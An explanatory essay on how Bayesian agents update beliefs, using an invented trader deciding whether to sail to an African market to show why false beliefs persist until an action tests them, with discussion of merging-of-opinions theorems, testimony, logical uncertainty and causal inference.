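# Why a Bayesian agent's false beliefs about the world or itself persist until evidence tests them

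## What a Bayesian agent is and how it changes its mind

A Bayesian agent is an idealised decision-maker that holds its beliefs as probabilities and revises them by Bayes' rule whenever it observes something. It then takes the action it expects to turn out best, given its current beliefs. The core idea dates to a 1763 paper by Thomas Bayes. Philosophers use the Bayesian agent to study how beliefs should respond to evidence, and AI researchers use it to study machines that learn by acting.

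A Bayesian agent can start with false beliefs, and Bayes' rule reliably corrects them given the right observations. But when an agent acts, its actions influence what it observes, so a false belief may keep it from making the observations that would expose the error. Which false beliefs can persist this way, and for how long, depends on how the agent's updating and actions affect each other.

### Credence and Bayes' rule

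People hold some beliefs more strongly than others. In an example adapted from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, a person is sure that she is alive, fairly confident that she will live until her next conference talk, and less confident that the talk will go well. Philosophers call the strength of a belief a credence and write it as a number between 0 and 1. When exactly one of several possibilities must be true, a coherent person's credences in them add up to 1.

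An agent divides its credence among hypotheses. A hypothesis here is a complete account of how observations arise, including what would follow from each action the agent might take. The agent's credence in a hypothesis before an observation is the prior, and its credence afterwards is the posterior. The agent updates the prior to the posterior using the likelihood, which is the probability the hypothesis gave to what the agent then saw. The term is an unfortunate choice, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* concedes, because a likelihood measures how well a hypothesis predicted the data, not how likely the hypothesis is.

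General relativity, for example, entailed that the Sun would deflect passing light, so the likelihood of that observation under the theory was 1. When astronomers saw the deflection during the eclipse of 29 May 1919, physicists who had thought the deflection improbable had reason to raise their credence in the theory substantially.

For two rival hypotheses the rule is simplest in odds, that is, as the ratio of one credence to the other. Written out, as in the University of Dundee's *3.11 Bayes' rule*, it comes to this:

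posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Introduction to Bayes' rule* (2016) gives the example of a patient from a population with one sick person for every four healthy ones. The prior odds of sickness are 1:4, a probability of 0.2. A test comes back positive for 90 per cent of the sick and 30 per cent of the healthy, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 3:1. Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives posterior odds of 3:4, a probability of 3/7, or about 0.43, so the patient is still more likely to be healthy than sick.

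A negative result has a ratio of 10:70, or 1:7, and would have cut the odds to 1:28. A second positive result, if its errors were independent of the first one's, would multiply the odds by three again to 9:4, and the patient would then probably be sick. Only the ratio determines how far the odds move, so a rarer sign that appears in 9 per cent of the sick and 3 per cent of the healthy would have moved them exactly as far as the first positive result did.

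Bayes' rule does not determine the prior, and Bayesians disagree about how to choose it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, subjective Bayesians permit any coherent prior. Objective Bayesians also want it to be free of bias, which roughly means spreading credence evenly across certain possibilities unless there is a reason not to. The choice matters even when the evidence is simple. After seeing a hundred black ravens, a person may become more or less confident that the next raven will be black, depending on which coherent prior she started with. A hypothesis with a prior of zero stays at zero whatever the likelihood ratio, because zero times anything is zero.

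### From believer to agent

So far the believer has only sat and revised. The usual bridge from belief to action is a bet: someone with a credence of 0.43 in a proposition should be willing to pay $43, or anything less, for a ticket worth $100 if the proposition is true. (People who hate betting are an awkward exception, and philosophers have argued about them at length.)

Expected utility extends the bet to actions in general. The agent gives each possible outcome a number for how good it is, weights that number by the outcome's probability, and picks the action with the highest total. Suppose treating Yudkowsky's patient has a utility of 10 if she is sick and −4 if she is healthy. Treatment then has an expected utility of −1.2 before the test and +2 after a positive result, so a positive result changes the doctor's decision as well as his belief.

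Most actions bring rewards over time, and an endless stream of rewards can add up to infinity, in which case the agent cannot use the totals to compare actions. The standard remedy is to multiply each reward by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for every period of delay. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 100 that is ten periods away counts as about 35 now, and the next 29 periods account for more than 95 per cent of the total weight given to the future.

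Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), describes how such an agent interacts with its environment. In each period the agent takes an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number measuring how well the agent is doing. The agent uses both to update its beliefs, then acts again. Its history is the list of its past actions, observations and rewards. In Leike's example of a robot, the actions are motor movements and data packets sent over a network, and the observations are data from its cameras and other sensors.

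A policy is a rule that specifies which action the agent takes after each possible history, including histories that never occur. Similarly, a hypothesis gives probabilities for what the agent will observe next, given any history and any next action. It therefore includes predictions about actions the agent never takes, and those predictions can be wrong.

With many hypotheses instead of two, Bayes' rule takes the form that appears in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019):

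w(ν | h) = w(ν) × P_ν(h) / P_ξ(h)

Here h is the history so far, w(ν) is the prior of a hypothesis ν, and P_ν(h) is the probability that ν assigned to that history. The denominator, P_ξ(h), is the average of these probabilities over all the agent's hypotheses, each weighted by its prior. A hypothesis gains credence if it assigned the history a higher probability than this average, and loses credence if it assigned a lower one.

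The probability of a history depends partly on how the environment responds and partly on which actions the policy selects, but the posterior given that history does not depend on the policy. The policy contributes the same factor under every hypothesis, so the factor appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. The agent therefore learns about the world from what happens after it acts, not from the fact that it chose to act that way. The policy still helps determine which history the agent puts into the formula.

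### World-model and self-model

Leike's loop sharply separates the agent from its environment. He calls this the dualistic model and notes that it suits a chess program. It suits a robot less well, because a robot is physically part of the world it acts on. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates the difference with two characters. Alexei acts on his universe from outside and observes the results. Emmy lives inside hers, so the action she takes is itself a fact about the environment she is trying to understand. She is also smaller than her environment, too small to hold an accurate and detailed model of it.

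An agent in Emmy's position needs two kinds of beliefs. Its world-model is what it believes about its surroundings. Its self-model is what it believes about its own abilities, motives, body and future actions. For example, a robot's world-model might include the belief that a corridor is ten metres long, and its self-model might include the belief that its left wheel will last that distance. The expected utility of driving down the corridor depends on both beliefs, so an error in either can keep the robot where it is.

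The cancellation in the formula above depends on the dualistic picture, in which the agent learns nothing from observing its own choices. But an agent that is unsure of its own motives can learn something about them by noticing what it does.

### Spectators and agents

A spectator is an agent whose data arrive independently of her opinions, like someone who reads a rain gauge every morning. The best-known reassurance about Bayesian belief fits her well. Gong, Kadane and colleagues (2020), in *Deceptive Credences*, describe it as a familiar defence of the subjective view. Under a variety of conditions, people who begin with different opinions, none of them fixed at 0 or 1, and who share a growing body of evidence will, with probability 1, become certain of the truth about the hypotheses that interest them. The evidence must bear on the question and keep coming. A spectator's evidence may not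 meet these requirements, but her beliefs can't be the cause.

An agent's beliefs affect what evidence it receives. They determine which action has the highest expected utility, the action determines what the agent can observe, and the observation shapes its next beliefs. The simplest environment in Leike's thesis, a row of slot machines, already has this structure. Each machine has its own fixed distribution of payouts, and the player pulls one lever at a time. A player who never pulls the third lever has no data on the third machine, however long she plays.

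Most real inquirers' beliefs affect which evidence they gather. In 1919 the Sun deflected starlight regardless of what anyone believed about gravity, but the observations came from two expeditions, which took place only because someone thought they were worth making.

An agent has a weaker guarantee than a spectator. It covers on-policy beliefs, which are beliefs about what happens when the agent follows its own policy. Leike proves that if the agent assigns the true environment a prior probability above zero, then whatever policy it follows, its estimate of that policy's value converges to the true value with probability 1, where value means expected discounted reward. This result is strong because it holds even for very complex environments and assumes very little about the prior.

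It also doesn't cover what the agent does not do. Leike himself notes that another policy may be worth more than the present one, and that an agent that underrates it may never follow it and so never learn its value. The agent ends up well informed about the policy it follows, but its beliefs about other policies depend on its prior and its history, and may be badly wrong.

An action is on-policy even if the agent takes it only occasionally, so the guarantee would cover every action if the agent occasionally tried them all. Exploration means trying an action for what it may reveal, even though another looks better on the agent's current beliefs. *Monte-Carlo utility estimates for Bayesian reinforcement learning* (2013) describes the resulting choice between estimating the environment better, so that the agent can make better decisions later, and acting on its best guess for immediate gain.

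### A trader and a distant market

In an invented example, a trader lives far from a market in Africa. Each season she can do business at home or load a ship and sail to the market. She has two hypotheses about what would happen if she went. Under M, journeys to that market fail and she would come back poorer. Under T, they are more profitable than a season at home. T is true, and she has not ruled it out, but she gives M far more credence.

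The two models give the same probabilities for everything in her home town, including the harvest, the price of cloth, and whether a given customer settles his debts. The example also assumes that no letter, returning sailor or change in local prices carries any news of the African market, a strong assumption that real markets often violate.

Her reasoning is sound. Her prior is coherent, which is all the subjective view requires, and she applies Bayes' rule correctly to everything she sees. She stays at home because she considers M much more probable, which gives staying the higher expected utility. Her on-policy beliefs are also accurate, since she knows what a season at home is worth and is seldom surprised by one. Her only mistake is in the part of her world-model that concerns a journey she does not make.

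A voyage would be a test, an action whose possible results have different probabilities under M and T. A season at home adds another page to her ledger but tests neither, because every entry on that page had the same probability under both.

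## Why evidence that fits both models leaves a belief unchanged

The trader's opinion of the African market stays the same however many seasons she spends at home. This follows from Bayes' rule alone, and the derivation is short.

### The odds between two equivalent models

Bayes' rule works through a record one observation at a time. The posterior after the first season becomes the prior for the second, and so on, so the likelihood ratios multiply:

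odds of T to M after n observations = prior odds × r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ

Each r is the likelihood ratio of T to M for one observation, given everything before it and the action just taken.

Suppose T and M give equal probabilities to everything the trader could observe while she follows her policy of staying at home. If both give a good harvest probability p, the likelihood ratio for a good harvest is p/p, or 1. The ratio is also 1 for a bad harvest, a fall in the price of cloth and every other entry in the ledger. Each observation multiplies the odds by 1, so the odds stay equal to the prior odds however many observations she makes. Such hypotheses are called observationally equivalent under that policy.

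The probability p cancels, so a surprising observation has no more effect on the trader's credence in T than a dull one. A flood that both models put at one in a thousand may ruin her and change many of her other beliefs, but its likelihood ratio is still 1. The result also doesn't depend on which model is true. If two traders start with the same prior and stay at home all their lives, one in a world where T holds and the other in a world where M holds, their ledgers come from the same distribution and neither trader's credence in T ever changes.

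The odds between the equivalent hypotheses stay fixed, but the credence in each can still change. Suppose the trader starts with 76 per cent on M, 4 per cent on T and 20 per cent on a third hypothesis, under which the cloth trade in her home town is certain to collapse within a year. A year later, cloth sells as well as ever. Her credence in the third hypothesis drops to zero, and M and T rise in proportion to 95 and 5 per cent. Her credence in T has gone up by a quarter, but the odds of T to M are still 1:19 because she has learned nothing about Africa.

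Whether M and T predict the same evidence depends on the trader's policy as well as on the hypotheses, since a trader who sails would see evidence that distinguishes them. The predictions also have to match exactly for the belief to stay unchanged. If the entries in the ledger favoured T by an average ratio of 1.01 (a geometric average, because ratios multiply), a thousand of them would multiply the odds of T by about 21,000 and raise its probability to 99.9 per cent. The example therefore relies heavily on the assumption that no letter or returning sailor ever brings the trader news.

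An agent with far more hypotheses can get stuck in the same way. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, considers every computable environment and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, construct an environment that copies the forecasts of an ordinary AIXI prior as long as the agent follows a chosen policy, and departs from them only after the agent deviates. If the odds of the copy to the original start at 10:1, they stay at 10:1 as long as the agent keeps to the policy. Including every computable environment in the prior does not prevent this, because every observation the agent makes while following the policy has the same probability under the copy as under the original.

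### A thousand seasons and three voyages

The trader initially gives M a probability of 95 per cent and T a probability of 5 per cent, so the odds of T to M are 1:19. A voyage makes a profit with probability 0.9 under T and 0.1 under M. The likelihood ratio of T to M is therefore 9:1 for a profitable voyage and 1:9 for a losing one.

| What she has observed | Odds of T to M | Credence in T |
|---|---|---|
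| Nothing yet | 1:19 | 5% |
| 1,000 seasons at home | 1:19 | 5% |
| One profitable voyage | 9:19 | 32% |
| Two profitable voyages | 81:19 | 81% |
| Three profitable voyages | 729:19 | 97% |
| One losing voyage | 1:171 | 0.6% |

One profitable voyage changes her belief more than the thousand seasons did, although she still thinks M is more likely. After a second, she favors the other model, and after a third, she is nearly certain of it.

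A test can also mislead. Even if T is true, one voyage in ten loses money, and if her first voyage is one of these, her belief in T falls to 0.6 per cent, further from the truth. A later profit exactly cancels the loss, so she then needs three profits instead of two to reach 81 per cent. If she keeps sailing, such bad luck only delays her, because under T profits outnumber losses nine to one in the long run.

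### Why thinking about the voyage does not replace it

She might hope to save herself the trip by considering carefully what it would show. Before sailing she can work out the chance of a profit. It is 0.05 × 0.9 under T plus 0.95 × 0.1 under M, or 0.14 in all. She also knows what she would believe afterwards: T would stand at 0.321 after a profit and at 0.006 after a loss. Weighting each posterior by the chance of reaching it gives, up to rounding,

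0.14 × 0.321 + 0.86 × 0.006 = 0.05

which is the credence she already has.

The numbers are not special. Yudkowsky's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* gives the general derivation. A hypothesis H can be true together with some piece of evidence E or true without it, and the two cases add up to the whole probability of H:

P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

The left-hand side is the prior, and the right-hand side is the average posterior, weighted by the probability the agent assigns to each result. Mathematicians call this identity the law of total expectation, one of the older names listed in LessWrong's entry on the principle. If the trader expected the voyage to raise her credence on average, she would have grounds to raise it now, and her present 5 per cent would be a mistake by her own standards.

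The identity fixes only the average change, so the trader can still predict quite confidently which way a voyage would move her. She gives an 86 per cent chance to a loss, which would lower T by about 4 points, and a 14 per cent chance to a profit, which would raise it by about 27. Weighted by their probabilities, the two changes cancel, so she can't foresee any net correction. Imagining the voyage therefore gives her no hint that she is wrong, and the result she thinks most likely would strengthen her mistake.

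An outsider who knows that T is true can predict how the trader's belief will be corrected. He gives a profit a probability of 0.9, so he expects her credence in T to be about 29 per cent after one voyage. If he knew instead that M was true, he would expect it to be under 4 per cent. Bayesian Spectacles' *Geometric Intuition for a Surprising Result* gives an example in which two models start level at 0.50. A model's expected posterior is 0.60 if it is true and 0.40 if it is false, so the expected gain and the expected loss are equal. Evidence tends to favour the truth, but the trader can't use either of the outsider's figures unless she already knows which model is true, and she would have to sail to find that out.

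Planning a longer series of voyages does not change the trader's expected credence in T. Three profits in a row would take her to 97 per cent, but she gives that run only a 3.7 per cent chance, whereas under T its chance is 73 per cent. Averaged over all the ways three voyages could go, her credence in T is still 5 per cent. Leike states the general result that, from the agent's own point of view, the posterior of a hypothesis is a martingale, a quantity whose expected future value always equals its present one. He adds that such a posterior converges to some limit with probability 1, though the limit need not be the truth. If the trader stays at home, her credence stays at 5 per cent, so that is its limit whether or not T is true.

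More thought might still correct her if she had added up her old accounts wrongly or overlooked a consequence of what she already knew. Anticipating a result is different, because she doesn't yet have the result.

### What merging of opinions guarantees

A theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 seems to conflict with this. Under one condition, two observers who start with different probabilities and watch the same endless stream of data will come to agree about its future. If one observer's probabilities match the true process, the other's forecasts converge to the correct ones.

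QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* states and proves the theorem. Q is the true probability distribution over infinite sequences of observations, and P is the agent's. After n observations, dₙ is the largest gap between the probabilities that P and Q now assign to any future event, from the next observation to infinitely long patterns. If Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P, then dₙ goes to zero with probability 1 under Q.

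Absolute continuity means that whatever has probability zero for the agent also has probability zero in fact, so the agent has not ruled out anything that could really happen. This covers infinite sequences as well as finite ones, so it is not enough for the agent to think every finite sequence possible. In one of Leike's examples, an agent is certain that a coin lands heads a third of the time, when it actually lands heads two thirds of the time. The agent thinks every finite run of heads and tails possible, but it gives probability zero to heads making up more than half of all tosses in the long run, which is what will happen. Its forecast of heads on the next toss stays at a third forever, and the gap dₙ stays at 1, its maximum.

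The proof uses the same likelihood ratios as the trader's odds. Let Zₙ be the probability that Q gave to the first n observations divided by the probability that P gave to them. Each new observation multiplies Zₙ by the ratio of the two forecasts for it. Absolute continuity ensures that Zₙ settles down, and that under the true process its limit Z is above zero. QuantEcon derives the exact relation

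dₙ = E[ |Z − Zₙ| given the data so far ] / 2Zₙ

where E is the expectation according to P. As Zₙ settles, the numerator shrinks to nothing while the denominator approaches a positive number, so the gap closes. Informally, once the running ratio has stopped moving, the factors that multiply it must all be close to 1, which means that the agent and the true process are giving nearly the same probabilities to whatever comes next.

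In QuantEcon's illustration, a sceptic starts by putting the chance of heads at about 0.11 and an optimist puts it at about 0.89. After they watch 600 tosses of a coin whose true chance of heads is 0.65, their forecasts for the next toss differ by about one percentage point. Their largest disagreement about the whole future falls more slowly, from 0.99 to 0.23, because it includes claims about the exact long-run frequency. The theorem guarantees only that the two merge with each other on sequences they themselves consider possible. It does not apply to a coin fixed at exactly 0.65, because both spread their credence smoothly over all frequencies and so give any single value probability zero. A different theorem covers that case.

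The trader meets the condition because she gives T a credence of 0.05. Her probability for any event is therefore at least a twentieth of its probability under T, so she gives no event that is possible under T a probability of zero. Leike's guarantee for on-policy beliefs relies on the same reasoning, by way of Blackwell and Dubins's theorem.

But the theorem concerns the data that the agent's policy generates. For the trader, these are harvests, prices and debts at home, and M and T agree on all of them. Since one of the two models is true, her forecasts for life at home are correct from the start. Her opinions have therefore already merged with the truth in the theorem's sense, even though she still gives T a probability of 5 per cent.

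A related theorem by Joseph Doob, which Gong and colleagues discuss, shows that an observer will, with probability 1, eventually become certain of the truth, but it covers only hypotheses that the full data sequence would settle. An endless ledger from home would settle whether harvests fail more than one year in ten, but not whether a voyage would have made a profit. Weaker versions of merging have the same limit. Lehrer and Smorodinsky's *Compatible Measures and Merging* considers a version that requires only that forecasts of the near future be accurate at almost all times, and these are still forecasts of what the observer will actually observe.

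So good forecasting doesn't show that a world-model is true. A forecaster is calibrated if the events she gives a 30 per cent chance happen 30 per cent of the time, and likewise for every other probability. The trader can be perfectly calibrated about harvests, prices and debts, yet put the chance that a voyage would be profitable at 14 per cent when it is really 90. The voyage never sails, so that forecast is never scored. Counting her correct guesses would be an even weaker check. In another of Leike's examples, a predictor assigns probability 1/4 to a digit being 1 when the true probability is 1/3. It guesses 0 every time, as a fully informed predictor would, so the two always make the same number of mistakes.

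### Untested, misread and excluded

The trader's belief persists because she hasn't tested it. A false belief can also survive tests, either because the agent misreads the result or because it gave the truth a prior of zero. These three cases can look alike from outside, since the agent goes on believing something false for years. Each corresponds to a different fault in the odds formula and so needs a different remedy.

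If the evidence so far fits both models equally well, it has not tested the agent's belief. The likelihood ratio is 1, and the agent is right to leave the belief unchanged. Its prior gives the truth some probability, and its arithmetic is correct. More evidence of this kind will not help, but a few observations that the two models predict differently will.

An agent that misreads a test uses the wrong ratio when the correct one is far from 1. Suppose the trader does sail and makes a profit, but attributes it to a freak shortage in Africa that year. She greatly overestimates how common such shortages are, and so thinks that even under M a voyage had a 60 per cent chance of making a profit. She therefore applies a ratio of 0.9 to 0.6, or 1.5, instead of 9. One profitable voyage raises her belief from 5 per cent to about 7, and three raise it to 15, whereas a correct reading of three would have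 raised it to 97. Further voyages help only slowly unless she also revises her estimate of how common shortages are.

The trader's belief about shortages is an auxiliary hypothesis, an assumption that links the belief under test to what she observes. Gershman (2018), in *How to never be wrong*, argues that a failed prediction can be blamed on such an assumption instead of on the belief under test, so beliefs may survive contrary evidence through rational inference alone. She fits his account because she applies Bayes' rule correctly to a wrong estimate of how often shortages occur.

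Other misreadings break the rules of probability. Yudkowsky recalls the complaint of Friedrich Spee von Langenfeld, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and wrote against the trials in 1631. If an accused woman was afraid in prison, the court took her fear as proof of guilt. If she was calm, it took that as proof too, because witches were said to put on a bold front. In any coherent set of probabilities, if calm raises the probability of guilt, fear must lower it, because the average posterior must equal the prior. The judges had settled on updating toward guilt before they saw how the woman behaved, although they believed they were testing the charge.

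An agent that gives the truth a prior of zero will never come to believe it, even if it tests the truth properly and reads the result correctly. A trader might give T no credence and know of no other rival to M. If she then made three profitable voyages in a row, which has a one in a thousand chance under M, her credence in M would remain at 100 per cent. She would be correct that the result favours T by 729:1, but her prior odds on T are zero, and multiplying them by 729 still gives zero.

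While these traders stay at home, it is impossible to tell them apart by their ledgers and difficult to do so by what they say about Africa, because someone who gives T a probability of 5 per cent sounds much like someone who gives it zero. After one profitable voyage, the trader who had simply never tested her belief assigns T a probability of 32 per cent, the one who blames shortages assigns it 7 per cent, and the one who had excluded T stays at zero. Only the first trader needed nothing more than the observation to change her belief substantially.

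## What can be corrected without a deliberate test

The trader learned nothing about Africa because the example assumed that no news of it reached her town. Real towns are not so isolated. If she stays at home but news can reach her, the claim that an agent must act to correct a mistaken model is too strong. How far the claim fails depends on how a correction could reach her.

### Observations that arrive unsought

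In 1822 a white stork turned up near the German village of Klütz with a 75-centimetre spear from central Africa in its neck. People then disagreed about where storks went in winter. Some thought they flew to distant countries, others that birds hibernated under water or turned into mice. The stork was evidence for migration even though nobody had set out to test these beliefs. Such a find was improbable on any of these accounts, but far more so if storks spent the winter under water. To use invented figures, if the find had a one-in-a-million chance under migration and a one-in-a-billion chance under hibernation, the likelihood ratio was 1,000:1 in favour of migration.

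The trader might have similar luck. Suppose that in one season out of a hundred, a storm drives a ship returning from trade at the African market into her harbour, and the captain shows her his books. They show a profit with probability 0.9 under T and 0.1 under M, so they move her odds as far as a voyage of her own would. But she can't make this happen, and she waits a hundred seasons on average for such a ship. She has about a two-in-three chance of never seeing one in a working life of forty seasons.

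An agent can also stumble on evidence while pursuing something else. Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026), in *Unintended Consequences*, model the story of a governor in colonial India who pays a bounty for dead cobras. He is certain that the bounty will reduce the number of snakes, so he sees nothing to learn from it and chooses it only because its expected utility, −1, beats the −2 of doing nothing. Local people start breeding cobras for the money, the snake population grows, and his actual utility is −5. He withdraws the bounty. It was a test, but he never meant it as one. (Bayes' rule alone could not have rescued a man who was certain. The model supplies him with fallback beliefs to adopt when something he thought impossible happens.)

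The same paper describes an imaginary tribe whose members perform a ritual before dawn every day because they believe the sun would not rise otherwise. They value performing the ritual at 9 and skipping it at 0, so they never skip it, and every sunrise fits both their model and the true one. Skipping the ritual once would correct them. The tribe and the governor both do what looks best to them, but only the governor's choice happens to be informative. Halpern and colleagues prove that in a world without chance, an agent that starts with a finite list of models including the true one must eventually stop changing its mind, because each change rules out at least one model. The agent may still settle on a false model, as the tribe does.

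### Testimony

A report is also an observation, with its own likelihood ratio. Suppose a sailor tells the trader that his one voyage to the market was profitable. The trader thinks sailors describe their results correctly 80 per cent of the time and otherwise claim the opposite. The chance that he reports a profit is then 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 under T and 0.26 under M, a ratio of about 2.8. His report raises her credence in T from 5 to 13 per cent, while a profitable voyage of her own would raise it to 32 per cent.

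A second sailor, back from a separate voyage with the same story, brings the combined ratio to 8.1, almost as high as she would get by going herself. A third raises her credence to 55 per cent. If a sailor is selling shares in his next voyage and would report a profit whatever had happened, his ratio is 1 and she learns nothing from him. She also learns nothing from a sailor who only repeats what another has already told her.

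In 1798 James Rennell drew a mountain range running from west to east across West Africa, partly to support his own theory about the course of the Niger. Other mapmakers copied it, and at least forty maps published by 1892 show these Mountains of Kong. A reader who treated the maps as forty independent pieces of evidence would have been almost certain that the mountains existed. Louis Gustave Binger established on an expedition between 1887 and 1889 that they did not.

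Geographers could also err by trusting a witness too little. The missionary Johannes Rebmann saw snow on Kilimanjaro in 1848 and published the news the following year. Most Europeans believed that snow could not exist so near the equator, and the Geographical Society of London attributed the report to malarial hallucination. Travellers began to confirm it only in 1861. Someone who misjudges the witness, thinking that a feverish missionary would report snow about as readily whether or not there was any, gives the report a likelihood ratio close to 1, and Bayes' rule then leaves his old opinion almost unchanged.

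The trader can correct a false belief without making the voyage herself if someone who has made it tells her what they found. This still depends on whom she chooses to ask and believe. If she talks only to merchants who have never left home, their agreement with her is very weak evidence that she is right.

### Indirect evidence

The trader may also see something at home that bears on Africa without coming from there. For this to work, some of her hypotheses must link the two places. Suppose she doubts the voyage mainly because she doubts that ships built in her town can survive the open sea. Her credences are as follows:

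| | T: voyages usually pay | M: voyages usually fail |
|---|---|---|
| Local ships are seaworthy | 4% | 16% |
| Local ships are not seaworthy | 1% | 79% |

Then a severe storm strikes the home coast, and every local ship survives. If she takes this as proof that the ships are seaworthy, the bottom row drops to zero. That leaves T and M at odds of 4 to 16, so her credence in T rises from 5 to 20 per cent, even though she has heard nothing from Africa.

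She learns nothing more about the market from further storms, because within the top row T and M make the same predictions about everything at home. The evidence has removed one reason for believing M but left others, such as a fear that the buyers in that market are poor. If she had thought T equally probable whether or not the ships were seaworthy, the storm would have left her credence in T at 5 per cent.

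Rebmann and his fellow missionary Jakob Erhardt reasoned in a similar way about the interior of East Africa, which geographers had supposed was an enormous mountain-land. In 1854 they noticed that travellers reported reaching a large body of water in the interior whichever stretch of coast they set out from, and concluded that a great valley with water in it must lie there. This corrected the geographers' error, but the missionaries' map merged Lakes Victoria, Tanganyika and Nyasa into a single L-shaped lake, since travellers from each starting point would have reached a shore whether there was one lake or three. Bwana Kheri, a Swahili caravan trader who knew the country beyond Lake Tanganyika, had maintained that the lakes were separate, and later investigation proved him right.

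Silence can also be evidence, if the agent expects more news under one hypothesis than under another. Suppose the trader thinks a thriving market (T) would send a ship her way in 2 per cent of seasons and a poor one (M) in 1 per cent. The likelihood ratio of T to M for an empty season is 0.98 to 0.99, which slightly favours M. After a hundred empty seasons, the odds of T have fallen from 1:19 to about 1:52. If T is true, there was a 13 per cent chance of a silence that long, and it has moved her further from the truth.

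### Thought alone

An ideal Bayesian gains nothing by thinking longer, because the theory assumes that it already knows every consequence of its beliefs. The axioms of probability build in this assumption, called logical omniscience, by giving every logical truth a probability of 1, however long its proof. The principle of conditionalization, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states it, tells an agent how to change its probabilities when it acquires new evidence, but not when it has only thought more. *Embedded World-Models*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, treats logical omniscience as central to classical Bayesian rationality and contrasts it with logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what one's own beliefs imply.

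Real traders are logically uncertain all the time. Suppose this trader arrived at odds of 1:19 partly because her father once sailed to the market and, by her sums, lost money. She later rechecks his accounts and finds that he made a profit. She had multiplied her odds by 1/9 instead of 9, so the correct odds are 81 times higher, at 81:19. Her credence in T rises from 5 to 81 per cent without any new observation.

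She might also notice a contradiction. If she gives T a credence of 5 per cent, but gives 10 per cent to the claim that T is true and the African buyers want cloth, she has made a mistake, because a conjunction can't be more probable than either of its parts. At least one of the numbers must change, but she can't work out which from logic alone.

I. J. Good, a British statistician, proposed that probability theory should allow probabilities to change through calculation alone, with no new empirical information. He called these dynamic probabilities (earlier, evolving probabilities). In chess, one of his examples, the rules and the position already determine who wins with perfect play, so a logically omniscient spectator would have no doubt about the result. But a player's confidence in a move rises and falls as she looks further ahead.

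Arithmetic illustrates the same point. Suppose an agent wants to know whether 1,763 is prime. About 13 per cent of numbers of that size are, so the agent can start with that probability. Finding that 2, 3 and 5 do not divide 1,763 raises the probability to about 50 per cent, and ruling out every other prime up to 37 raises it to about 90 per cent. Then the agent tries 41, finds that 41 times 43 is 1,763, and the probability drops to zero. Calculation can mislead for a while, but this one was bound to reach the right answer because the answer depended on nothing outside the calculation.

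Reasoning can also turn a known fact into new support for a theory. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit shifted slightly more than Newton's theory predicted. In 1915 Einstein worked out that general relativity accounted for the difference, which strengthened the case for the theory without any new observation. This is hard to explain by conditionalization, because the fact about Mercury already had a probability of 1, and conditioning on something already certain changes nothing. Philosophers call this the problem of old evidence, and Jeffrey, in *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, describes it as one of new explanations of common knowledge. Daniel Garber's answer is that the scientist learns that the theory implies the fact, and can update on that.

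Nobody has a simple general rule for such updates. Applying Bayes' rule requires knowing what probability each hypothesis gave to an observation, and a reasoner who hasn't worked this out doesn't know how much to credit each hypothesis. Starting with a prior over mathematical statements and updating on every theorem one proves doesn't solve the problem. MIRI explains that no prior a computer could calculate is consistent with all the consequences of a sufficiently rich theory, so the agent's beliefs can swing wildly instead of settling as proofs accumulate. Logical induction, a method by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, requires the agent to be safe only from guaranteed losses on bets that someone could work out quickly, rather than on every possible set of bets.

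Longer thought can even entrench an error. *Embedded Agency* describes a program that can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and first searches for proofs about what each choice would bring. Given enough time, it proves that if it takes the $10 it will get nothing, so it takes the $5. More searching does not correct this, because the proof is valid: the program never takes the $10, and anything follows from a false premise.

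The trader could correct her belief in an evening with the accounts because her father had sailed, so the records already held the evidence she needed. She had misread it. If M and T agree on the probability of every entry in her records, the likelihood ratio is 1, and even flawless reasoning about those records cannot change her odds between the two.

### A question that watching cannot settle

Some questions stay open even when the agent sees everything that happens. Suppose the trader records two facts each season. X is 1 if the warehouse by the harbour was full and 0 if it was not, and Y is 1 if foreign ships called and 0 if none did. Over many seasons the frequencies settle down:

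| | Y = 0 (no ships) | Y = 1 (ships) |
|---|---|---|
| X = 0 (not full) | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| X = 1 (full) | 0.05 | 0.45 |

Perhaps full warehouses (X) attract ships (Y), and the warehouse is full in half of all seasons, with ships calling with probability 0.9 when it is full and 0.1 when it is not. Or perhaps visiting ships place orders that lead merchants to fill the warehouse, so that Y causes X, with the same probabilities in the other direction. Both accounts give a season with a full warehouse and ships a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and they agree on the other three combinations, so every season has a likelihood ratio of 1 between them. *Causal Bayes Nets and the Do-Operator*, a set of course notes, explains that reversing the arrow only changes the order in which one multiplies the factors. Two causal diagrams that imply the same independencies among their variables, as these do,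 are Markov equivalent.

The accounts differ on what would happen if the trader filled the warehouse herself. If X causes Y, ships would then call with probability 0.9. If Y causes X, her grain would not affect the ships, and they would call with their average probability of 0.5. Each season in which she fills the warehouse therefore gives a ratio of 1.8 in favour of "X causes Y" if ships call, and 0.2 if they don't. If she does this in ten seasons and ships call in nine, the combined ratio is about 40:1 in favour of "X causes Y". If they call in only five, it is about 165:1 in favour of "Y causes X".

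The computer scientist Judea Pearl built his account of causation on this difference between seeing and doing. Seeing a full warehouse makes ships more probable under both hypotheses, but filling it makes them more probable only if X causes Y. The operation Pearl writes as do(X = 1) cuts X off from whatever normally determines it and leaves the rest of the system alone. The trader's test has to do the same, so she would do better to choose the seasons by tossing a coin. If she fills the warehouse only when she has heard that ships are coming, she recreates the old correlation and learns nothing about its direction. A learner that has only records of what other people did has the same problem, unless it knows how they chose.

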